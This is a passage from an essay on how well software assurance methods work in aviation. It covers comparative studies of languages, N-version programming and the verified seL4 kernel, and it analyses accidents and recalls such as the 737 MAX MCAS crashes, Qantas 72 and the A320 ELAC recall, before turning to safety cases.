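When the British Ministry of Defence bought the C-130J, a Lockheed Martin military transport aircraft, it had a contractor analyse software that developers had already cleared to level A or B under DO-178B. According to a summary by Amey (2004), who worked for Praxis, the company that sold SPARK, Ada code had about a tenth as many remaining errors as code in C-based languages, and SPARK code had significantly fewer than Ada.

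SPARK was central to the comparison because it was designed for formal proof. It leaves out features of Ada that make programs ambiguous or hard to analyse. Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings of Southampton University first formalised it in 1988, and Lockheed Martin used it for the C-130J's mission computer.

Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ published the figures in the journal CrossTalk in 2003. They cover many kinds of aircraft system, from flight control to anti-skid brakes, and do not separate the C-130J from other aircraft. The table shows anomalies per thousand lines of code.

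| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (generated code) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (generated code) |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

On average, SPARK code had about a sixth as many anomalies as ordinary Ada code. The gap between Ada and C varied more than Amey's summary suggests, with average anomaly rates for C ranging from about the same as Ada's to almost seven times as high. The best automatically generated Ada nearly matched SPARK, so language was probably not the only factor.

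An anomaly can be as minor as a value that the program writes and then overwrites without using, and German found that only about 1 percent of anomalies had safety implications. If that percentage were the same for every language, SPARK code would have one safety-related anomaly in every 25,000 lines, and average Ada code one in every 4,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because German does not give separate percentages for each language.

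The comparison favors SPARK because its tools detect many of the same anomalies that the British analysts were looking for, so SPARK programmers would have removed them before delivery. The low rate shows that the SPARK tools left little for the analysts to find, but not whether SPARK programs fail less often in flight. Different companies had also written different kinds of software in each language, and German does not report how many programs or lines of code each average is based on.

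German also found that level A software had no fewer anomalies than level B software. He takes this as evidence that even extensive testing doesn't remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. That seems right, but the finding is weak evidence against MC/DC or level A as a whole. The two levels share most of their objectives, so large differences would be surprising. MC/DC tests are not designed to find harmless overwritten values, and if 99 percent of the anomalies had no safety implications, the total could easily hide a difference in the number of dangerous ones. German gives no separate figures for the two levels.

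The article also reports that engineers reading the code independently found about 60 percent of all the anomalies. The most rigorous technique, proving code against a formal specification, covered around five lines per person per day. At that rate, even the smallest of the systems, with 3,000 lines, would have taken one person 600 working days. German put the average cost of analysing an aircraft's software after it was written at less than $13 million, or under 0.4 percent of the aircraft's development cost, and expected the analysis to cost less if developers did it as they wrote the code.

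### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming takes a majority vote among separately written versions of a program. The most optimistic predictions for this method assume that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether an imaginary missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. They worked separately, using the same specification. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran every version on a million new inputs and compared its results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

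The programs were good; six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed together.

To calculate how many joint failures independence predicts, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the measured failure rates of the versions. The probability that none fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

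Writing *P*₁ for the probability that exactly one version fails, the probability of a joint failure is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. With the measured rates, this comes to about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. The actual number was ten times as high. The usual statistical measure of the gap is

(1,255 − 126) / √126 ≈ 100

The result is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

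Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by only about 0.00015, so different small angles could look equal at the program's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180.

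All the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed affected programs from both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the joint failures. The programmers also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which suggests that the difficulty of the task led them to the same errors.

Voting still reduced failures. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 18 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the groups of three would have failed about once in a million inputs, more than 600 times less often than single versions. An engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the two extra programs.

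### The dispute over independent versions

The experiment angered some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection was that the students had programmed too casually and tested too little, so the experiment had not tried N-version programming as its supporters intended. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis described it at the time. Their programs also failed much less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27 percent of its inputs, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the inputs may have been unusually difficult.

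The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA experiment with six programs. The researchers had removed 82 faults from the programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, which is enough to defeat a majority vote. The UCLA researchers had not measured how often this happened.

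A larger NASA experiment later supported Knight and Leveson's finding. Researchers at four universities, including John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, produced 20 programs using a development method similar to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The analysis, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs failed about a thirtieth as often as single programs.

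The critics had a better case on what counts as a failure. They argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at the same time. If the versions give different wrong answers, the system can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Which of them is right depends on the system. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, which give the wings extra lift at low speed. If the programs disagree for too long, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land safely using backup procedures. An aircraft that needs continuous computer control cannot disconnect this way.

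Both experiments used small programs written at universities. Knight and Leveson's ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, and they limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. Their result was still enough to refute the idea that separate development guarantees independence, so a company that claims independence for its own programs has to produce evidence.

Cost used to keep most developers from trying N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have begun to experiment with them. But if people who work separately make the same mistakes, versions from a single model may well share even more of them.

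### Attackers against a verified kernel

In 2012, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which tested formal methods by having people try to break software built with them. Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of Minnesota rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

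Professional attackers had little trouble taking control of the original quadcopter. After the rebuild, they could not take control again, even with the source code and weeks to study it. On the helicopter, they started with control of a non-essential part of the mission computer. They could disrupt that part but could not use it to reach the critical software or interfere with the flight.

The main barrier was seL4, a microkernel developed at NICTA. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C match a formal specification of what the kernel should do. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on methods and tools that later projects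 could reuse.

Later proofs showed that seL4 enforces the access rules it is given, and that the compiled kernel matches the C code for some processors. A programmer can therefore put an untrusted program, such as the camera software, in its own compartment. Even if attackers take over that program completely, they can use only the memory and connections its compartment allows.

The proofs covered only the kernel. They assumed that the processor behaved as modeled, and they did not cover the kernel's startup code or every way that information could leak through timing. Linux and the camera software ran in compartments but were not proved correct. For the quadcopter's autopilot, Galois used a programming language that rules out common memory errors, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that the autopilot flies correctly. Someone also had to decide which compartments could communicate,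 and seL4 would not have blocked a route that was allowed by mistake.

The change in the attackers' results is impressive, but it can't be attributed to proof alone, because the engineers also redesigned the systems, secured their communications and replaced unsafe code. Nobody built a second helicopter with the same compartments and an unproved kernel, and it might also have survived, since the attackers had only a limited time to find a weakness. The attackers were also looking for ways to take control, so even a complete failure to break in would be little evidence about mistakes like the one in the flooded-runway requirement.

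HACMS also depended on specialists who could write proofs. A later DARPA programme, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), aims to let ordinary developers use formal tools and keep proofs up to date as the software changes. Collins Aerospace leads one of its teams and is again building on seL4. It would be useful to measure how long developers take to repair a proof after a typical change. CerTA FCS reported only one comparable figure, the eight hours for its modified design, which was for model checking by experienced users.

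### Why the contest needs repeating

In these studies, mistakes survived in unusual cases. In the sensor logic, the mistake appeared only when two sensors malfunctioned one after the other. On HETE-2, the untested code mostly handled broken equipment. The students' programs failed on borderline angles and on a geometrical case that several people forgot. More tests of normal operation would have found few of these mistakes. Model checking, coverage analysis and careful reading are more likely to expose them because they draw attention to cases that people overlook.

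None of the studies randomly assigned methods to teams or components. Rockwell Collins chose a component that suited its tools, companies chose the languages in the British analysis, and the HETE-2 testers always ran the functional tests first. Knight and Leveson's experiment used a million inputs, but all were for one programming problem. Testing more inputs would have measured those 27 programs more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the result holds for a flight-control system.

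A single contest is very weak evidence about which method is generally better. If testing and model checking were equally good, model checking would still win half of such contests by chance, leaving out ties, but it would win five out of five only about once in 32 attempts. Results from five independent pairs of teams, each working on a different component not chosen to suit either method, would therefore be much stronger evidence than CerTA FCS.

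Five contests as small as CerTA FCS, at roughly 325 hours each, would take one engineer about 1,600 hours, or a year, once the tools existed. A fair trial would cost more because the testers would need to run a proper test programme. Storm put integrated system testing at more than $1,200 an hour, so adding 100 hours of it to each contest would cost about $600,000. That is a lot for a research project but very little next to the cost of developing a new airliner.

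## What accidents, incidents and recalls show

The comparative studies used small programs or single components, and none measured failures on airline flights. Airlines have used certified software for decades, on about 27,000 jets by 2021. Defenders of DO-178C often point out that no fatal airliner crash has come from certified software that implemented its requirements incorrectly.

### One claim in several wordings

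John Rushby of SRI International, one of the researchers behind the work on fault-free software, made an early version of this claim in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011). Dewi Daniels, a software safety consultant, made it in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) and again in a message quoted in *A small taste of what we're up against* (Spriggs, 2018). Daniels (2020) then narrowed the claim, as did Daniels and Tudor (2022) in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Most recently, Levy and Perl (2026) used a broad version in *Bounding the Black Box* to argue that AI regulators should learn from aviation.

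| Date | Source | What has supposedly never caused an airliner crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Rushby | "software error" |
| 2014 | Daniels | "software failure" |
| 26 October 2018 | Daniels, quoted by Spriggs | "a software fault" |
| July 2020 | Daniels | "the software implementing the requirements incorrectly" |
| 2022 | Daniels and Tudor | DO-178B software failing "to implement its requirements correctly" |
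| 2026 | Levy and Perl | "a failure in software" certified under DO-178 |

Three days after the message of October 2018, the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes occurred. The flight-control software had apparently met its requirements, so the claim held only if it excluded faulty requirements. Daniels had made that distinction before the crashes, noting in 2014 that in most computer-related incidents on a published list, the software had correctly implemented an unsafe requirement.

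The version in Levy and Perl is harder to defend. Their source, Rushby's 2011 paper, predates the first MAX crash by seven years, and most readers would count what happened on the MAX as "a failure in software".

The claim appears to be true as worded, and none of the cases below contradicts it, but its qualifications exclude a lot. "Passenger service" excludes the Airbus A400M military transport that crashed near Seville on a test flight in 2015, killing four people, after a software installation had erased data that three of its engine controllers needed. Daniels and Tudor also count only "hull loss" accidents, in which the aircraft is destroyed or damaged beyond repair, so an upset that throws passengers against the ceiling does not count if the aircraft lands.

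The exclusion of faulty requirements matters most. The invented flooded-runway fault in the spoiler example resembles a real accident. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 touched down in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. Daniels and Tudor explain that its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because a requirement called for weight on both main landing-gear legs. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. In São Paulo in 2007, the pilot of another A320 pulled only one of the two thrust levers back on landing. The software would deploy equipment that helps stop the aircraft only if both levers were at idle or in reverse. The accident killed 199 people.

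Including the 346 deaths on the two MAX aircraft, 547 people died in four crashes in which the software did what an unsafe requirement specified. Investigators also found other causes in each crash, including pilots' actions.

### What else could explain the record

Even with its exclusions, the record is good evidence that fatal implementation faults are rare. If airliners have flown roughly a billion hours since DO-178B appeared, the formula for failure-free tests gives 99 percent confidence that implementation faults cause fewer than 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per flight hour. That bound is less than a twentieth of the 10⁻⁷ per hour that regulators originally allowed for all the systems on an aircraft.

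This calculation counts only crashes, and software can fail without causing one. Rushby knew of one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software. The programs concerned had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so Rushby put the failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Rushby then assumed that extensive testing of the whole aircraft limits a faulty program's failure probability to about 10⁻³. Under that assumption, a chance of about 10⁻⁴ that level A software is imperfect would be enough to explain the record:

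10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

Someone who gave DO-178B all the credit would instead conclude that it keeps the chance of imperfection down to about one in a billion.

Other factors could explain part of the record. Rushby lists thorough accident investigations, a few experienced suppliers, close supervision by the aircraft makers, and new aircraft that differ little from the old ones. Some of these may be weakening as companies outsource software to less experienced firms. Daniels worries that aircraft have depended on their software less than people think, because pilots have stepped in when it failed. In 2005, for example, a unit supplying air and motion data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth and upset the aircraft, but the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally.

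No public data separates these explanations. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to level D, and another would verify the same program to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A. The number of defects found at each step would show what the extra objectives achieve. He was responding partly to people who want to cut costs by dropping objectives, which could be dangerous if nobody knows which ones matter.

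The record is even less informative about proof. Developers verified most of this software with reviews and tests, so its success is no evidence that proof works better. And if implementation faults have caused no fatal crashes, replacing unit tests with proofs can't improve on that. Proof could still cut costs, prevent lesser incidents, or keep such crashes from happening as programs grow. Formal methods could help prevent crashes like those in Warsaw and São Paulo only if engineers applied them to the requirements.

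### Boeing 737 MAX

According to *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020), a MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Another crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were less than four months old.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, the engines produce extra lift that tends to raise the nose. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack was high and the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

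The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Jakarta aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain used the trim switches to bring it back up more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim the nose up enough. On the Addis Ababa aircraft, the sensor failed shortly after take-off.

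Three official reports explain how this design passed certification. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but didn't simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. When the sensor failed in flight, the pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and several warnings at once.

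Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that these assumptions about pilots were wrong and had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react in four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. If Boeing had rated the hazard catastrophic in its assessment, the rules would have excluded the design, because they do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

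MCAS also changed during development. The first version moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and activated only when both angle of attack and g-force were high. Boeing later needed MCAS at low speeds too, so for those speeds it dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. A reply in the mailing-list thread *Correctness by Construction* cites the House committee's finding that Boeing changed the activation conditions without revisiting the hazard assessment.

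In the same thread, Daniels (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, saw no evidence that the software violated its requirements, and suggested that the engineers had considered only one activation of MCAS. Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that the stabilizer starts 5 degrees from its nose-down limit, each activation moves it 2.5 degrees towards that limit, and the pilot recovers 1.5 degrees before the next. The first activation would leave the stabilizer 2.5 degrees from the limit, and the fourth would reach it.

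| Activation | Degrees left after MCAS acts | Degrees left after the pilot corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

After one activation, the stabilizer is still halfway from its limit, but the fourth activation drives it all the way.

A proof that the MCAS code met its low-level requirements would have succeeded. A model checker could have exposed the fault if given a safety property such as "if one sensor fails, the stabilizer never moves further than the pilot can counteract with the control column", and it would have returned a sequence of events much like the one in the table. But if an engineer had also built Boeing's assumption into the model, so that the pilot always made a full correction within four seconds, the result might have been a proof that the design was safe.

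The assumption about pilots was therefore decisive. No formal tool could have tested it, but a simulator session with a realistic sensor failure and ordinary airline crews might have. Another contributor to *Correctness by Construction* knew of no rule requiring the results of such human-factors studies to feed back into the safety analysis or the software level.

Seven years before the first crash, Rushby had identified the step from system requirements to software requirements as a weak point. He recommended using formal methods in the safety analysis, or adding a simple monitor that checks the safety requirements in flight. Boeing's redesign of MCAS is close to the second idea. The software now compares the two sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it leaves the pilot enough control to override it.

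Bergstra and Burgess (2020) question whether the software process was sound. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* describes four flaws in that process that could have contributed to the crashes. These are hypotheses, since Bergstra and Burgess were outsiders relying on public discussion. But they raise a fair objection to the narrow claim: under it, the software counts as a success even if engineers implemented a dangerous requirement without challenging it.

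### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched down twice while cruising off Western Australia. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the pitch-downs to a combination of a faulty air data unit and an algorithm in the flight-control computers.

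The A330 has three such units, and each supplies an angle-of-attack value. The computers normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed too much from the median of all three, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a unit's value stayed wrong for more than a second, they stopped using that unit. This method handled a single spike or a permanent failure well.

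Unit 1 instead sent many short spikes, and two of them arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The table shows the effect with simplified numbers.

| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2° | 2° | 2° |
| 0 seconds | 50° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 0.5 seconds | 2° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50° | 2° | 26° |

When the holding period ended, the computers accepted the current average, which happened to include the second spike. They calculated that the wing was about to stall and pushed the nose down. Unit 1 had returned to normal between the spikes, so its value was never wrong long enough for the computers to reject it.

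The Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in that time is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so ordinary flight testing had almost no chance of finding it. The investigators never established what made unit 1 malfunction. They considered a particle of radiation as a possible trigger but lacked enough evidence to confirm it.

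The algorithm's designers had not considered frequent spikes, so proving that the code implemented the algorithm would not have revealed the problem. Model checking would have suited the algorithm well, because its logic is small and the failure takes only a few steps. An engineer could have specified that whenever units 2 and 3 are right, the value the computers use must stay close to the values from those units.

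The result would have depended on how the engineer modelled a broken unit. A model that allowed only expected failures, such as a reading that sticks or drifts, would have missed the spikes, while one that let unit 1 send any value at any time would have included them. Such broad assumptions can expose failures nobody foresaw, but they also produce counterexamples that could never happen on a real aircraft, and engineers then have to sort through them.

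### The Boeing 787's generator controllers

In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after being switched on continuously for 248 days. A software counter in the generator control units would overflow, and the units would go into a fail-safe mode. If the airline had started all four main units at the same time, they would shut off power together, possibly in flight. Boeing had found the problem in the laboratory, and no aircraft had lost power this way. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals until Boeing could change the software.

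The FAA did not publish the code, but the number of days suggests how the counter worked. A signed 32-bit integer can count up to 2³¹ − 1. If it goes up by one every hundredth of a second, it overflows after

2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836.48 seconds

Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 248.55 days.

Duplicate equipment gives no protection against a fault like this, because identical units that start together also overflow together. A large total of operating hours is also weak evidence that no such fault exists. A thousand generator controllers that each ran for 200 days would have accumulated 4.8 million hours without an overflow. Daniels and Tudor use a similar example, a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, to criticise statistical methods that treat every run of a program as an independent trial. They also point out that running a million copies for an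 hour each provides no evidence about the second hour.

A sound analyzer could find this overflow easily, or prove that it can't happen, depending on one assumption. As an illustration, suppose an engineer analyzes this line, which runs every 10 milliseconds:

`ticks = ticks + 1;`

If the running time has no limit, the tool warns that `ticks` may overflow. Airbus gave Astrée a ten-hour limit for a similar counter. With that limit, `ticks` stays below 1/500 of its maximum, and the tool proves that it doesn't overflow.

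The proof applies to an aircraft whose computer restarts before every flight. If the airline leaves the power on between flights, the proof is still mathematically correct, but its limit no longer describes the aircraft. No public evidence shows that anyone analyzed the 787's controllers this way. Such an analysis would have caught the fault only if the specification gave the longest time between restarts, which depends on what airlines and mechanics do. Testers could also have found the fault without formal tools by setting the counter to just below its maximum and letting it run for a few seconds.

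### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM*, an independent copy of the NTSB's record, says the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. According to preliminary information in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's accident investigation bureau, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was switching between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

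Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act before the next flight. Its alert to operators, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), describes a vulnerability to solar flares in the ELAC B computer when it runs software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus had found no such vulnerability in earlier software for the ELAC B or in any software for the newer ELAC E. It told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, which it expected to take three hours.

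Airbus (2025) referred publicly only to "a significant number" of aircraft, while news agencies reported about 6,000. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, about 550 of which might need the change. The FAA estimated labour costs of $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for those 550, not including any parts.

Investigators have established that the aircraft pitched down, but they have not concluded that the weakness Airbus identified in ELAC B computers running L104 was the cause. In its record, the NTSB cites "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor" and describes the investigation as ongoing. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* replaced the emergency directive of November 2025. It kept the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft and allowed airlines to install approved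 versions besides L103+. EASA still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", and mentioned neither radiation nor software design as the cause.

There is also still no proof that radiation struck the computer on this flight. A particle that flips a bit in memory may leave no lasting damage, so investigators may have nothing to find. No one has published what changed between L103+ and L104, or whether the weakness lies in a requirement, the design or the code.

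A member of a system safety mailing list asked how a software update could solve a problem caused by radiation. The safety analyst Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, replied that new software could in theory be more susceptible than earlier versions. Ladkin suggested that the computers running L104 might contain different hardware, or that L104 might act on data that radiation can easily corrupt. Different hardware is less likely, because Airbus's instructions allowed many airlines to fix the problem by loading L103+ onto the same computer.

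An invented example shows how software can make a difference. Suppose a program reads the angle of attack every 10 milliseconds and uses each reading directly. If a flipped bit changes the stored value from 2 degrees to 50, a fresh reading replaces it 10 milliseconds later. Now suppose a new version smooths the readings:

`angle = 0.99 * angle + 0.01 * reading;`

The program now carries most of the error from each cycle into the next. After one second (100 cycles), the stored angle is still about 18 degrees too high (48 × 0.99¹⁰⁰). The smoothing might otherwise be a sensible improvement.

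A proof about this line would assume that `angle` keeps its value until the program changes it, so the proof would not reveal the problem. Unit proof, Astrée and CompCert rely on the same assumption. Airbus has used all three kinds of method on other software, but has not published how it verified L104. If radiation caused the problem, a proof that L104's source code met its requirements could still have been correct.

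To catch such a fault, engineers would need a specification that allows for damaged memory, such as "after any single bit changes, the elevator command returns to within one degree of the correct value within 50 milliseconds". They could check a small program against it with a model checker that can flip one bit at any step. For a large program, they could flip bits in the real computer while it controls a simulated aircraft. Such tests can cover only some combinations of bit, moment and flight condition, so engineers would flip bits in the values that the program stores longest.

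In this case, verification missed a weakness that later appeared in service. Airlines could remove it quickly because the previous version was still available. The people aboard were fortunate that the first known event was mild.

### The 737 MAX flight management fault

A less dangerous fault delayed certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 10 in autumn 2026. It affects versions 14 and 14.1 of the flight management software, which calculates the route and guides the autopilot along it. According to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*, the fault can occur when the crew breaks off a precision approach, climbs away and then changes the flight plan. The aircraft may then switch from vertical navigation, which follows the route's altitude and speed limits, to a simpler mode in which the pilots have to observe those limits themselves.

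The Canadian airline WestJet first came across the fault in November 2024, according to Ostrower's *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (2026). Boeing decided in February 2025 that the fault was not a safety issue, but opened a formal review after hearing more from airlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* reports that Boeing did not tell its other customers for nearly two years.

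On 2 October 2026, an FAA review board concluded that the fault was not a safety risk. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the agency's reason, which is that pilots keep full control and receive "clear and unambiguous" indications. This reasonably distinguishes the fault from MCAS, which moved the stabilizer against the pilots' efforts. But the crew still has extra work at a busy moment close to the ground, and the FAA's judgement again depends on how they respond.

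Airlines were more cautious than the regulator. Ostrower reports that US airlines had avoided the newer software for years because of this and other glitches, and kept using a version almost a decade old. Southwest and United told Boeing they would not accept new aircraft with the affected versions. AirNav Radar reports that Boeing expected a permanent fix in 2028, though it was trying to deliver it sooner.

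Neither Boeing nor the FAA has said publicly whether the code departs from its requirements or the requirements themselves are at fault. Nobody was hurt, so the case does not affect the zero-fatality claim either way. It shows how little flight testing can establish about rare sequences. Boeing flew the MAX 10 for more than 2,060 hours before its final certification flight in July. Even if no fault of a given kind appears in that time, we can be 99 percent confident only that it occurs less than about once in 450 hours.

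Model checking is a good match for this kind of fault, as Rockwell Collins' results with similar mode-selection logic suggest. One possible property is

`AG((vnav & plan_changed & !pilot_selects_other) -> AX vnav)`

If the aircraft is in vertical navigation and the pilot changes the flight plan without selecting another mode, vertical navigation must stay on in the next step. A checker would look for a violation after every possible sequence of events, including an abandoned approach.

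The property may be too strict, though. If the pilot deletes the altitudes the computer needs, vertical navigation may have nothing left to follow, so switching it off could be the right response. The engineers would have to list the changes that justify leaving the mode and specify how to warn the crew. If they accepted every automatic exit as intended behaviour, the checker would find no violation even though the pilots would still lose the guidance.

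## Structured arguments for safety, and what is known about their value

In several of these accidents, the weak point was an assumption about the world rather than a mistake in the code. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to MCAS within four seconds, and the A320's designers assumed that an aircraft on the runway would have weight on both main legs. An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is meant to expose assumptions like these so that someone can challenge them. According to slides by Rushby (2016), the railway and nuclear industries and makers of infusion pumps already use assurance cases.

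DO-178C gives the developer a list of objectives. The applicant and the regulator agree on how the developer will meet them, and the applicant later shows that the developer did. Daw and Holloway call this a checklist approach in *From Skepticism to Understanding*. They consider it efficient for mature technology, where people already agree on what a developer should show. The writer of an assurance case must also propose the objectives and explain why meeting them would make the system safe enough.

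### The parts of an argument

A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the code meets its contract". Evidence is a known fact that supports a claim, such as a test result or a completed proof. The argument explains why the evidence is good enough. An assumption is something the case relies on without arguing for it. A rebuttal, or defeater, is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it.

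A widely used British definition requires a safety case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) leaves those adjectives out, because a document can be a safety case and still be a bad one.

For the `clamp` function from the Airbus example, the top claim might be that it limits the rudder command safely. The case might rest on six supporting claims.

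| Supporting claim | Evidence | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are safe at every airspeed | Aerodynamic analysis, flight tests | Choosing which flight conditions to examine |
| The contract captures what the designers need | Independent review | Comparing a formula with an English sentence |
| The C code meets the contract | Unit proof with Frama-C | Very little, if the tool is sound |
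| Callers respect min ≤ max, and no runtime error occurs | Analysis with Astrée | Choosing the input ranges |
| The machine code behaves like the C code | CompCert's theorem | Trusting the definitions of C and assembly language |
| The function works on the real computer | Integration tests | Deciding when to stop testing |

The proof establishes the third claim for every permitted input, but the top claim depends on all six. More work on the completed proof would add almost nothing, while a mistake in the limits could still be fatal.

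One possible rebuttal is that the contract is too weak, like the earlier version, which a function that always returns `min` could satisfy. The complete contract, with its three cases, rules out that function. Another rebuttal is that radiation could change the result after `clamp` has calculated it. The proof doesn't cover this, so the safety argument would need other evidence, such as bit-flipping tests.

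Arguments of this kind played a small part in the development of DO-333. Researchers at the University of York and the defence company QinetiQ studied how to argue that a replacement for testing, such as proof, gives evidence at least as convincing as the tests it replaces. Holloway and Graydon report that the subgroup drafting DO-333 considered these researchers' unpublished results.

### The argument inside DO-178C

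If meeting DO-178C's objectives is enough to make software acceptable, there must be an argument that it is. In September 2012, NASA and the FAA agreed to reconstruct that argument. Holloway and Graydon, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, stayed as close as they could to the text of DO-178C and its supporting documents. Where the documents gave no reason for an objective, Holloway and Graydon did not supply one.

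At level D, the main argument that the software is correct rests on two claims: the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Concluding that correct software is also safe requires assuming that a separate safety process has already put everything necessary for safety into the system requirements. If that assumption is false, the software can be correct and still unsafe, as it was on the 737 MAX.

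Most of the other objectives belong to a second argument, about how much confidence the main one deserves. It includes planning, quality assurance and document control. Holloway and Graydon also put the low-level requirements there. In their reconstruction, unit proof therefore increases confidence that the code satisfies the high-level requirements, but does not directly support the claim of safety. Everything level A adds to level B also concerns confidence.

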